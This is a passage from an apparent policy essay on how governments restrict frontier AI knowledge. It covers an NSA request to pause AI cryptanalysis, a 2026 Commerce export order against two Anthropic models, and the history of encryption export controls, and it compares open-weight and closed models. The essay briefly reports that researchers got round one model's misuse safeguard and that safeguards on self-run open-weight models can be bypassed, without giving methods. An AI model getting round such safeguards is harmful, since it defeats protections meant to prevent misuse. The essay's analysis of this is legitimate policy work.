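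The companies confirmed some of the story in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The companies had consulted officials on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models, including those used only by their own staff, from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not mention a pause or a request from the NSA.

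Reports of the request rely on unnamed sources. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* story of 3 December, in which people familiar with the matter said that the NSA had asked both companies to stop this research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. An Axios article of 6 December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), reported that the companies had been talking to the administration since the summer. They had not broken the encryption but believed that they plausibly could with enough computing power. The article also reported, without naming a source, that officials had asked for a pause, and said it was unclear whether every company had agreed.

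Reuters went further the same day, in a story that Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two unnamed sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. Google had stopped in November and, according to one source, Anthropic in October. The NSA was considering whether to require government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, to limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in ciphers with AI models, and to demand a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, repeated the story but noted that her outlet had not verified it.

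These reports agree on the main point, though they may share some sources. Among named people, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to confirming that point. He said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field, but he was defending its authority and did not describe what it had asked for.

If Reuters is right, the NSA is seeking what it failed to get in 1981. A first look at papers would remove its old complaint that journals received them when it did, and a clearance rule would make review compulsory, as Davida predicted. Foreign researchers might suffer as Davida did. One source told Reuters that some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose access to it.

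The agency is in a stronger position than in 1977 in one respect, because it has to persuade three companies that have reasons to stay on good terms with the government, instead of dozens of professors who want to publish. Secrecy lasts while those who have the knowledge are few, willing to keep it secret, and ahead of everyone else. In 2026 they are few and seem mostly willing.

It is much less certain that they are far enough ahead. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that a third may mainly need a strong enough model. Reuters cites estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If the American discoveries date from the summer, a Chinese laboratory working on the same problem could have made them already. The estimates are of general ability, though, and such work may take more computing power than a rival can spare. Christopher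 Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." A monopoly on the IBM attack did last sixteen years, but only a few dozen people were in a position to break it.

Delay would still be useful here because organisations can switch to newer algorithms that don't share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI aim to finish switching in the first half of 2027. The secret has to last about another six months to protect just those two companies, and many others will probably take longer to switch.

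A pause in research is different from secrecy and may work against it, because companies that pause stop extending their lead while rivals abroad can continue. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The best argument for a pause is that it limits how much can be stolen. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work.

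### Would secrecy hold for methods of automating AI research?

The same test applies to the methods that leading laboratories use to make AI do their research. A government worried about a runaway speed-up might want to keep these methods from spreading. The companies already treat many of them as trade secrets and need no secrecy order to do so. Applying for a patent would require them to disclose the invention.

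Outsiders can't easily establish how many companies or people know the methods. At least three American companies are working on the problem, and the people who know the methods change jobs. Karpathy, for instance, recently joined Anthropic. Confidentiality agreements can stop people from taking documents, but can't easily stop them from remembering which approaches failed.

Willingness to keep AI research secret is mixed. Each company wants to keep its methods from the others, but it also sells models that can do some of the work of building AI models. A customer who uses one to run experiments learns what is possible and can build similar software around another model. Researchers like Lambert publish their methods on purpose.

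The lead is probably short. Besides the 90 days in the Reuters story, there is an estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) that the nearest Chinese company might take about six months to catch up if the United States stopped on its own. Neither figure is specific to research automation. But demand for research automation looks much more like the demand for public-key cryptography than the demand for the IBM attack, since every AI developer wants to automate its research and many are trying. That comparison suggests secrecy would protect any single method for months, or perhaps a year or two.

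AI research favours the leaders more than the GCHQ case suggests. GCHQ's secret was a fixed idea, and it was no longer secret once Rivest and his colleagues had found it. An AI laboratory's methods keep changing, so a rival who copies last year's version may still be behind. This advantage comes from working faster, and a secrecy rule adds little to it. The rule could even reduce the advantage if it slowed the laboratory down by sending each result to a reviewer first.

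Scher and colleagues want to restrict research that leads towards AI far beyond human ability. They conclude that one country can't do it alone, so they propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its inspectors could enforce limits on large training runs by tracking specialised chips, which are expensive and which developers need by the thousand. To enforce limits on research, inspectors would have to rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers, because one person with a whiteboard can come up with a new idea for training a model.

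## Deemed exports: restricting people by nationality

An engineer in California may explain a design to a colleague on a work visa, who takes that knowledge home some years later. American export law addresses this with the deemed export rule, which treats telling a foreigner something inside the United States as sending it to the foreigner's own country. The rule caused trouble for people who worked on cryptography in the 1990s, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used the same idea to cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models.

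### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) for the Commerce Department. Under its regulation *§ 734.13 Export*, a person exports an item by sending it out of the United States in any manner, including over a network. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country also counts as an export, called a deemed export. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The law treats the export as going to the country where the foreign person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, so an engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

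The deemed export rule doesn't cover object code, so a company may let a foreign employee in Ohio run a finished program without a licence, although it might need one to send the same program to Moscow. The rule also doesn't apply to US citizens, permanent residents or "protected individuals" such as refugees, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*, and most organisations that apply for these licences are universities, research institutes and companies in fields such as computing and medicine.

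The reach of the deemed export rule depends on what counts as a "release". Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.15*, a person releases technology by letting a foreigner inspect something in a way that reveals it, or by passing it on in speech or writing. The older definition, in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 734.2 Important EAR terms and principles* (2014), was broader, because a foreigner's visual inspection of American equipment was enough. BIS narrowed it in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), explaining that someone who glances at a machine may learn nothing about how to build it, and that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing.

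BIS took other positions in 2016 that matter for AI. It confirmed that the EAR do not control services as such, apart from a few cases such as work on missiles and chemical weapons. It also holds anyone who uses a password to take technology out of a database responsible for the release, not whoever put the technology there, unless the owner knew what would happen.

### Encryption and foreign colleagues

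Encryption moved to the Commerce Department in December 1996. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), exempted encryption software from the deemed-export rule but still applied the rule to know-how. A company that wanted a foreign engineer on a work visa to help design its encryption chips could need a licence before his colleagues explained the existing design to him. Americans also needed a licence to give foreigners certain technical help with making encryption products abroad.

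The rules also complicated teaching. The EAR does not cover what universities teach in their ordinary courses, but the bureau did not extend this exemption to encryption software. A lecturer who explained a cipher to a class that included foreign students therefore had to worry about one of them taking the program home on a disk. Under the State Department's earlier rules, Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had felt obliged to keep foreign students out of his course on computers and the law.

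The code itself was much harder to control. Posting encryption software on the internet counted as an export unless the person posting it took precautions. The bureau considered it enough for the server to check that each machine requesting the file was in the United States, display a notice about the export rules, and make the user confirm that he understood them. The server checked the machine's location, not the user's citizenship, so a foreign student in Ohio could download the software. Once one copy had reached a foreign server, anyone could download it from there, and foreigners who wrote their own ciphers could post them without US government permission.

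So the controls on people most burdened those who worked openly with foreigners in companies and classrooms, and did little to stop anyone willing to send a file abroad quietly. *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) removed most of the burden on employers by allowing American companies to share encryption technology with their foreign employees in the United States without a review. It kept the restrictions on nationals of seven countries, including Iran and Cuba.

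### The order of 12 June 2026

According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, three days after releasing Fable 5. Lutnick ordered the company to stop exporting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any destination, and to stop giving any foreign national access, wherever that person was, unless it had a licence. The order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick issued it after officials learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse.

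Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to a Reuters story in iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had taken part in testing Fable 5 and approved its release. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). It also threatened the company with criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

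Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended both models for everybody because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A provider typically has a customer's email address, payment details and internet address, none of which proves citizenship. Nationality is even harder to check for API requests, because the provider may know only which company's software sent them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), another law firm's guide, advised customers to trace every internal tool and automated agent that might call the models, since a foreign contractor could be using the models without knowing it.

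The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without a public rule. The bureau had used these notices for sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick cited section 744.22 of the EAR, which concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. He also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

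Neither fits well. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that Lutnick took a section about a few countries' military intelligence and applied it to every foreigner in the world, without explaining which military uses the models made possible. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked him whether the department had followed § 4817's consultation and public-notice process. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the department's letter and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

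Lutnick lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable 5 stayed under control and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that he withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, expressly including deemed exports. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day with a stricter filter, and committed to giving officials early access to important new models.

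Nationality was an odd thing to regulate, because a weak safeguard is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign spy. *The Anthropic episode*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offers a plausible explanation. Officials were worried about safety, and export law was the only power immediately available to them, so they wrote the order as an export control.

### Does a user receive the model?

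The order could lawfully apply to ordinary users only if BIS had the authority to control the models and if letting a foreigner use them counted as exporting or releasing them.

The first condition is easier to meet. Model weights are an item under the EAR. The Biden administration put the weights of some advanced models on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025, which is probably why Lutnick needed a special letter. Controls on weights matter for the employees who handle them. Even for these employees, the deemed-export rule is an imperfect fit, because it exempts object code, and weights are about as unreadable. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, though, access to weights is probably a release of technology.

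The second condition is the weak point. A customer with hosted access gets answers but never the weights, the architecture or the source code. For a foreigner in Ohio, the issue is whether the answers reveal the model's technology, and BIS said in 2016 that access alone reveals nothing. For a foreigner in Toronto, the issue is whether an item has left the country, and only the answers have. BIS has also treated cloud computing, in which customers use software on a provider's machines, as a service outside the EAR. Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, adds that in January 2026 the House passed a Remote Access Security Act to bring such use under export law, which it would hardly have needed to do if the law already covered it. That is only modest evidence, since Congress sometimes passes laws to remove doubt.

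Commerce's best argument rests on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A company that sends a model millions of well-chosen questions and trains on the replies can gain much of the original's ability without obtaining its weights. Access on that scale does pass on something of the model, and Anthropic could not easily deny this, because it has complained of distillation by Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek.

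The essay gives two replies. First, someone who could distil a model but hasn't done so has only potential access. Second, engineers can reconstruct source code from object code with enough labour, yet the regulations exempt object code from the deemed-export rule, so the possibility of laborious extraction doesn't seem to be enough for a deemed export. The second reply is limited, because the regulations explicitly exempt object code but not AI models, and the exemption doesn't apply to a program that someone sends abroad. But Commerce's argument has a further problem. Distillation takes a great many requests, so at most it would justify requiring a licence for customers who send requests in bulk, and the order also covered a Canadian lawyer who asked ten questions a day.

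Restricting access to AI models through Treasury sanctions would have been no easier. The sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the emergency-powers law behind them exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

### Can a single answer be a controlled export?

Another theory avoids the problem of release because it concerns the model's answers, which do reach the user. If the text of an answer is controlled technology, sending it to a foreigner is an export. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that current law already works this way, because the definitions depend on what information is for, regardless of whether a person or a machine produced it. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about military equipment. In at least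 one category, each model produced information that probably counts as controlled under the State Department's arms rules. The testers did not build anything, so they don't know how accurate the answers were.

The article argues that the company running the model is the exporter, because it decides who gets access, and that it would face civil liability even if a user had tricked the model. BIS's example of the stolen password suggests that the user would be responsible instead. But the comparison is loose, because a database already contains the secret when the thief logs in, whereas a model composes its answer on request.

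Training models on public text doesn't help much either, because an answer may combine scattered facts into something that nobody has published, and a private reply to one customer is not a publication. Sorting such cases can take an expert hours. Whether a licence is needed also depends on the recipient, since an answer that requires none for a Canadian in Canada may require one for a South African in Texas. A model can't make these judgments when it has to reply within seconds to someone it can't identify.

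Lutnick did not rely on the theory. He named two whole models and no particular answers, and answers nobody has requested yet look like potential access again. Rozenshtein thinks concern about dangerous answers could support a ban on all foreign use only as a precaution, if Anthropic's filters were not good enough. The company and the government disagreed about whether they were.

The theory would apply unevenly to AI-assisted model development. Technology for developing advanced AI chips is on the Commerce Department's control list, so a competent answer about accelerator design might need a licence. But a language model has not normally been a controlled item since the department withdrew its rule on weights, so information on how to pretrain one is not controlled technology either. A restriction based on this theory would cover one of the subjects that Anthropic filtered in June and miss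 most of the others.

### The lawsuit

No court has decided any of these questions. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, filed *Legion Legaltech v. United States* in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion wanted the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction. Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around it, and that the government had exceeded its powers under both the export-control and emergency-powers laws (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). It dropped the case once Anthropic had restored access, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

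The government therefore keeps a power that nobody has tested. According to S&P Global, Kessler said at the July hearing that companies had now learned his bureau could restrict a model's spread if its developer stayed out of the voluntary reviews the White House set up in June. A company that needs officials' goodwill for its next release has little reason to challenge that claim in court.

### A laboratory with mostly foreign-born staff

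Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad. They conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of these companies' engineers. This doesn't follow, because many people born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents, and the ban doesn't apply to them.

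Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 technical staff, 700 of them born abroad. If 200 of those 700 have become citizens and another 200 are permanent residents or refugees, the ban covers the remaining 300, or 30 per cent of the technical staff. The split is invented, and the share might well be higher at a young company that recruits straight from universities.

Restricting even 30 per cent of staff would disrupt most teams. If the 300 are spread across teams at random, a team of five has about a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵) of having no restricted members, and a team of eight about 6 per cent. Managers would have to keep the restricted model out of most shared work or reorganise the laboratory by nationality. Rozenshtein warned in June that the staff who lost access could include some of those best able to repair the safeguard that had alarmed the government. Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted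 Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, four days before he released Fable 5 to the public.

Laboratories could comply with a milder rule by using Technology Control Plans, as universities and defence contractors do. These plans set out who may see what and back this up with screening, logs, training and audits. An employer can do this because it has already seen its workers' immigration papers. The plan doesn't remove the need for licences, and a researcher who has to wait months for one may prefer a job in London or Beijing.

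### Identity checks and a nationality gate

Anthropic has since prepared for another such order. Its privacy policy now allows it to collect data on citizenship and nationality, which HSF Kramer presumes is an effort to comply with the directive. Collecting the data does not verify it, however, and when the company reopened Fable 5, its announcement described new classifiers and closer work with the government but no nationality check for ordinary users.

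A development gate based on nationality would be easier to run than the June order if it were combined with a filter like Anthropic's. The provider could ask for a passport only when the filter flagged a request, which Anthropic expected to be rare, so it would not have to switch off a model for the whole world. The provider would also learn who was trying to build what. The burden would fall on Americans without a passport at hand, foreign researchers with harmless projects, and API customers, who would have to identify their own users.

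Restricting the model by nationality would probably do little to deny foreign developers its help. A foreign company could hire an American consultant to question the model, and because training code is not normally a controlled item, the consultant could usually email the answers abroad legally. Even the encryption rules were stricter, since someone who downloaded a program in Ohio still needed a licence to send it overseas. Foreign developers could also turn to open-weight models, and within days of the June order companies in other countries were advertising theirs as free of American export risk. The restriction would also have no effect on a reckless start-up in California whose staff are American citizens.

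Officials would probably not restrict access purely by nationality for long. In January 2000 BIS largely stopped asking about the nationality of people who worked on encryption for American companies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its nationality restriction after two weeks with a list of trusted organisations, whose employees could use Mythos 5 whatever their nationality. An organisation has an address, a legal department and something to lose, and officials can judge its security. Admitting organisations on those grounds would address the worry about careless developers more directly than checking passports, though officials who can change the list at any time can also use it to reward their friends.

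## The exception for published material

The Commerce Department can decide which organisations may use a model on Anthropic's computers, but not who may read a book already in the shops. American export law reflects this limit by leaving published material outside the EAR. Information or software counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from a bookshop, an open conference or a website. Anyone may then send it anywhere without a licence.

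Under this exception, officials don't have to license material that a foreign buyer could find in a library. The exception also avoids a conflict with the First Amendment, because requiring a licence to publish restricts speech. It causes little trouble for most technology, since someone who has read a paper on jet engines is still far from having one. But someone who has a cipher's source code very nearly has the cipher, and someone who has a model's weights has the model.

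### Paper and disk

In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer at Qualcomm, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that includes printed source code for several ciphers. The department, which then controlled encryption exports, replied in March that the book was in the public domain and outside its control. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code. In May the department ruled that the disk was a munition, because each program on it was in a separate file that a computer could turn into working software. Karn sued to challenge the ruling.

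The distinction had some basis. Someone who types out a cipher from a book will make mistakes, and one wrong digit in a table can break the cipher. But only one person has to do the typing, and after that the typed copy works as well as the disk.

When President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department in 1996, the exception for published material would have exempted any encryption program on a public website from export controls. He therefore ordered the department to control encryption software for what it does, regardless of any information it might convey. The department's rule removed published encryption software from the exception but kept printed source code in it. Officials reserved the option to restrict printed code that a scanner could read, but never did.

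### How PGP left the country

By then one strong encryption program had been available abroad for more than five years. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) so that ordinary people could encrypt their email with public-key cryptography. He hurried to finish it in 1991 because a Senate bill would have pressed makers of secure communications equipment to let the government read messages. In June he gave the program away, and a friend posted it on American bulletin boards and internet discussion groups. People in other countries soon had copies. Volunteers outside the United States did much of the work on the next major version and released it from abroad in September 1992, so it did not have to be exported from the United States.

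In February 1993 the Customs Service began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Federal prosecutors in California kept the case open for three years and closed it in January 1996, without charging him or explaining the decision. The investigation could not reverse PGP's spread, and it made the program famous. It may also have made other programmers more cautious, though that is harder to measure.

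Zimmermann's supporters then deliberately used the exception for books. MIT Press published the source code of one version in 1995. In 1997 Zimmermann's company printed the code of version 5.0 in a set of books with more than 6,000 pages. Each line included a checksum, a short code computed from the line's characters, so that misread letters could be detected. Anyone could legally carry the books to Europe. A group led by Ståle Schumacher at the University of Oslo scanned them. By its own count, more than 70 people spent over 1,000 hours on the work, or about ten minutes a page. The result, PGP 5.0i, was free to download anywhere in the world.

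PGP's foreign users therefore got around the rule on electronic copies with a one-time effort of about two days' work from each of 70 volunteers. The rule was a greater burden on American companies, since few of them could sell a product by asking customers to scan it.

### An email instead of a licence

In January 2000 the Commerce Department stopped requiring licenses for encryption source code that was already public, under a provision called License Exception TSU ("technology and software, unrestricted"). Programmers could post the code on the open internet if they emailed the department the web address or a copy. They could not knowingly send it to the seven countries that remained restricted, but posting it where people in those countries might download it did not count as knowingly sending it. The 1996 rule had required the server to check where each downloading machine was.

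The department had stopped trying to deny anyone the code and asked only for an email about it. In March 2021 it dropped even that requirement for source code that uses standard cryptography. It still requires the email for code that uses proprietary or unpublished methods, which its experts are less likely to know.

### Published weights

The Biden administration followed the same approach when it put model weights on the control list in January 2025. The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which was more than almost any developer had used at the time. It did not cover published weights, because the department judged that, for the time being, the benefits of letting people publish them outweighed the risks. The department also exempted any closed model that was less capable than the best published one, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal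 it. The list of controlled models would therefore have shrunk whenever someone published a better one. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* traces the exemption for published weights partly to the backlash against a Californian safety bill, vetoed in 2024, that had covered open models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the whole rule.

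The order of June 2026 did not apply to published weights either, and foreign developers quickly pointed this out. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the order. Its licence lets anyone use and modify the model, and the company promised access without borders. The government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and Sakana, a Japanese company, advertised its Fugu Ultra as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser regard all three as responses to Washington. The advertising clearly was, but training a model takes more than a few days, so these developers would have had something to release that month anyway.

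GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at the time, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI, a testing centre, is part of the Commerce Department, as is the bureau that issued the June order. CAISI also found that the model was no substitute for the ones Anthropic had switched off, because its overall ability was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

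### How far behind the open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate of the lag. It measures the lag from the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored as high as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model that anyone can download. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no one had published the weights of a better model.

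Raschka used an index of general ability, but others have measured the lag differently. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists one research group's estimates, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by the British government's AI institute. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of the software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person.

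| Estimate | Date | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of software tasks | 4.4 months |
| British institute, in Semafor | August 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Several fields, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
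| CAISI | April 2026 | Several fields, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

Open models tend to lag further behind closed ones on tests that are closer to programming. Mozilla promotes open-source software, so it has no reason to exaggerate the lag. By Mozilla's fit, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the best closed model can complete a twelve-hour job half the time, the best open model can complete a job of about seven hours half the time. Open models are improving faster, however, with their task length doubling every 3.9 months.

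The measured gap between open and restricted models depends heavily on the test. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the restricted model of April 2026, at 90%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, the scores were 42% and 80%. Developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on material close to a public test, which would make an open model look better than it is. The PortBench tasks may also be harder. Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 fell between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 looks generous, since CAISI scored it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

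For machine-learning engineering the evidence is thin and points the other way. The pseudonymous analysis *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) put Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, level with Claude Fable 5 on KernelBench, a test of writing fast kernels for graphics chips. Kernels for some other chips are on Anthropic's list of blocked tasks. On general ability, the same analysis placed Kimi K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) also judged that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding jobs that had made Anthropic's fortune. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it had made particularly large gains in work that requires repeated coding and debugging, which is much of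 what AI engineers do. A developer who wants help with kernels may therefore lose very little by downloading a model, while one who wants a large program written from scratch may lose a lot.

### What a gate can withhold

A development gate can't take away more than the difference between the gated model and the best one left. If the gated model scores *G* on some kind of work, the fallback *F*, the best rival with hosted access *R* and the best open-weight model *O*, the gate withholds

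*G* − max(*F*, *R*, *O*)

and it withholds nothing once any of the last three has caught up.

In the summer of 2026, the gated model was Mythos Preview, which scored 80.1 on PortBench in CAISI's results. The best downloadable model in those results, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 43.8, so someone who could use nothing else lost 36 points. A customer who accepted Opus 4.8, the fallback that Anthropic chose for Fable 5, lost 19. A customer with an OpenAI account could use GPT-5.5, which scored 78.0, and lost only 2, which is within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 did worse than Opus 4.8 on the coding tests in Anthropic's system card, so its advantage on PortBench may not carry over to other work. The open-weight model determines only the minimum capability available to everyone, and that minimum hardly matters as long as one leading company sells what another restricts, except to people whom every company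 turns away.

A gate lasts until an open model is as good as the gated one. Analysts usually quote a backward-looking lag instead, the time since a closed model was as good as today's open one. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which beats it on Raschka's index, became available for download 148 days later. For Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, the wait was 64 days. So on general ability, the gate on Fable 5 was effective for at most about five months, and the gate on Fable 5.1 for at most about two. The wait is longer after a big jump. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimated in July that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview about eight and a half months after its release, although Kimi K3 was then only about five months behind by the backward-looking measure.

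Anthropic can renew the effect by restricting access to each new model as it appears. The help a rival gets is then always some months old. The rival also has to run the open model itself or pay someone who does, and running Kimi K3.1 Pro takes a lot of hardware because it has three trillion weights.

### Whether to restrict open weights

A government that wanted its access controls to work for longer would have to stop people from publishing good models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported in July that the two companies were warning officials about powerful open-weight models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. He is right. CAISI notes that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, so a filter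 like the one on Fable 5 would be useless there. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and others saw a risk of regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies that asked for them. That suspicion is reasonable because both companies sell closed models, but Amodei's point is true either way.

Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against it. A ban on publishing American weights would have achieved little, because developers would have switched to a better Chinese model. On Raschka's index on 3 December, the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A ban on Chinese models in the United States, such as the one Senator Josh Hawley proposed in 2025, would restrict a reckless start-up in California, which the deemed-export rule can't do. It would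 not affect developers in China, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing the Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

Just Security proposed that developers assess each model before release and give only vetted researchers access to those that could, for example, help people design biological weapons. It argued that export controls would force open developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end openness without stopping theft or the use of intermediaries. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) expects restrictions to push people towards smuggled chips, offshore providers and models run unobserved, so governments would see less and be little safer. He would put safeguards into the chips instead. His evidence is mostly about chips and office workers who use forbidden chatbots.

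The supply of open weights also depends on why companies release them. Moonshot ran out of computing power and had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3. Releasing the weights could let other companies run the model on their own machines (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). A company in that position has a business reason to publish only while it lacks the computers to serve everyone. The programmers who scanned PGP, by contrast, wanted everybody to have it, and no change in their finances would have made them stop.

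### When a few months matter

A lag of a few months, which all these calculations treat as small, may matter more if AI is speeding up its own development. In June, METR's tests supported Anthropic's view that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR had changed its estimate by November. METR found that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. At twice the speed, a three-month lag contains as much progress as a six-month lag did before. Mowshowitz thinks that AI that can improve itself without people may be less than a year away. If so, a delay of a few months could cover a good part of the time left to prepare.

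How much a gate slows a rival depends on how much of the speed-up comes from the newest models. Suppose a rival with full access to them would work at twice its old pace. If the best open-weight model lets it work at 1.8 times the old pace, then over six months behind the gate it loses 1.2 months of progress, measured at the old pace. If the open model allows only 1.3 times, it loses 4.2 months. The figures 1.8 and 1.3 are invented, and twice the old pace is probably too high for a customer, because Anthropic's own staff also have unreleased models and far more computing power.

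Outsiders can't easily replace the invented figures with real ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

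## Code as speech: what the courts decided

In the 1990s three people challenged the encryption controls in court, arguing that source code is speech and that the First Amendment therefore bars the government from requiring a licence to publish it. The longest-lasting order against the controls was in force for about two weeks and protected only people who wanted to use, discuss or publish one particular program. Many people now believe that the courts struck the controls down. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy* reported a ruling to that effect in May 1999, but the court withdrew it less than five months later.

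### Three lawsuits

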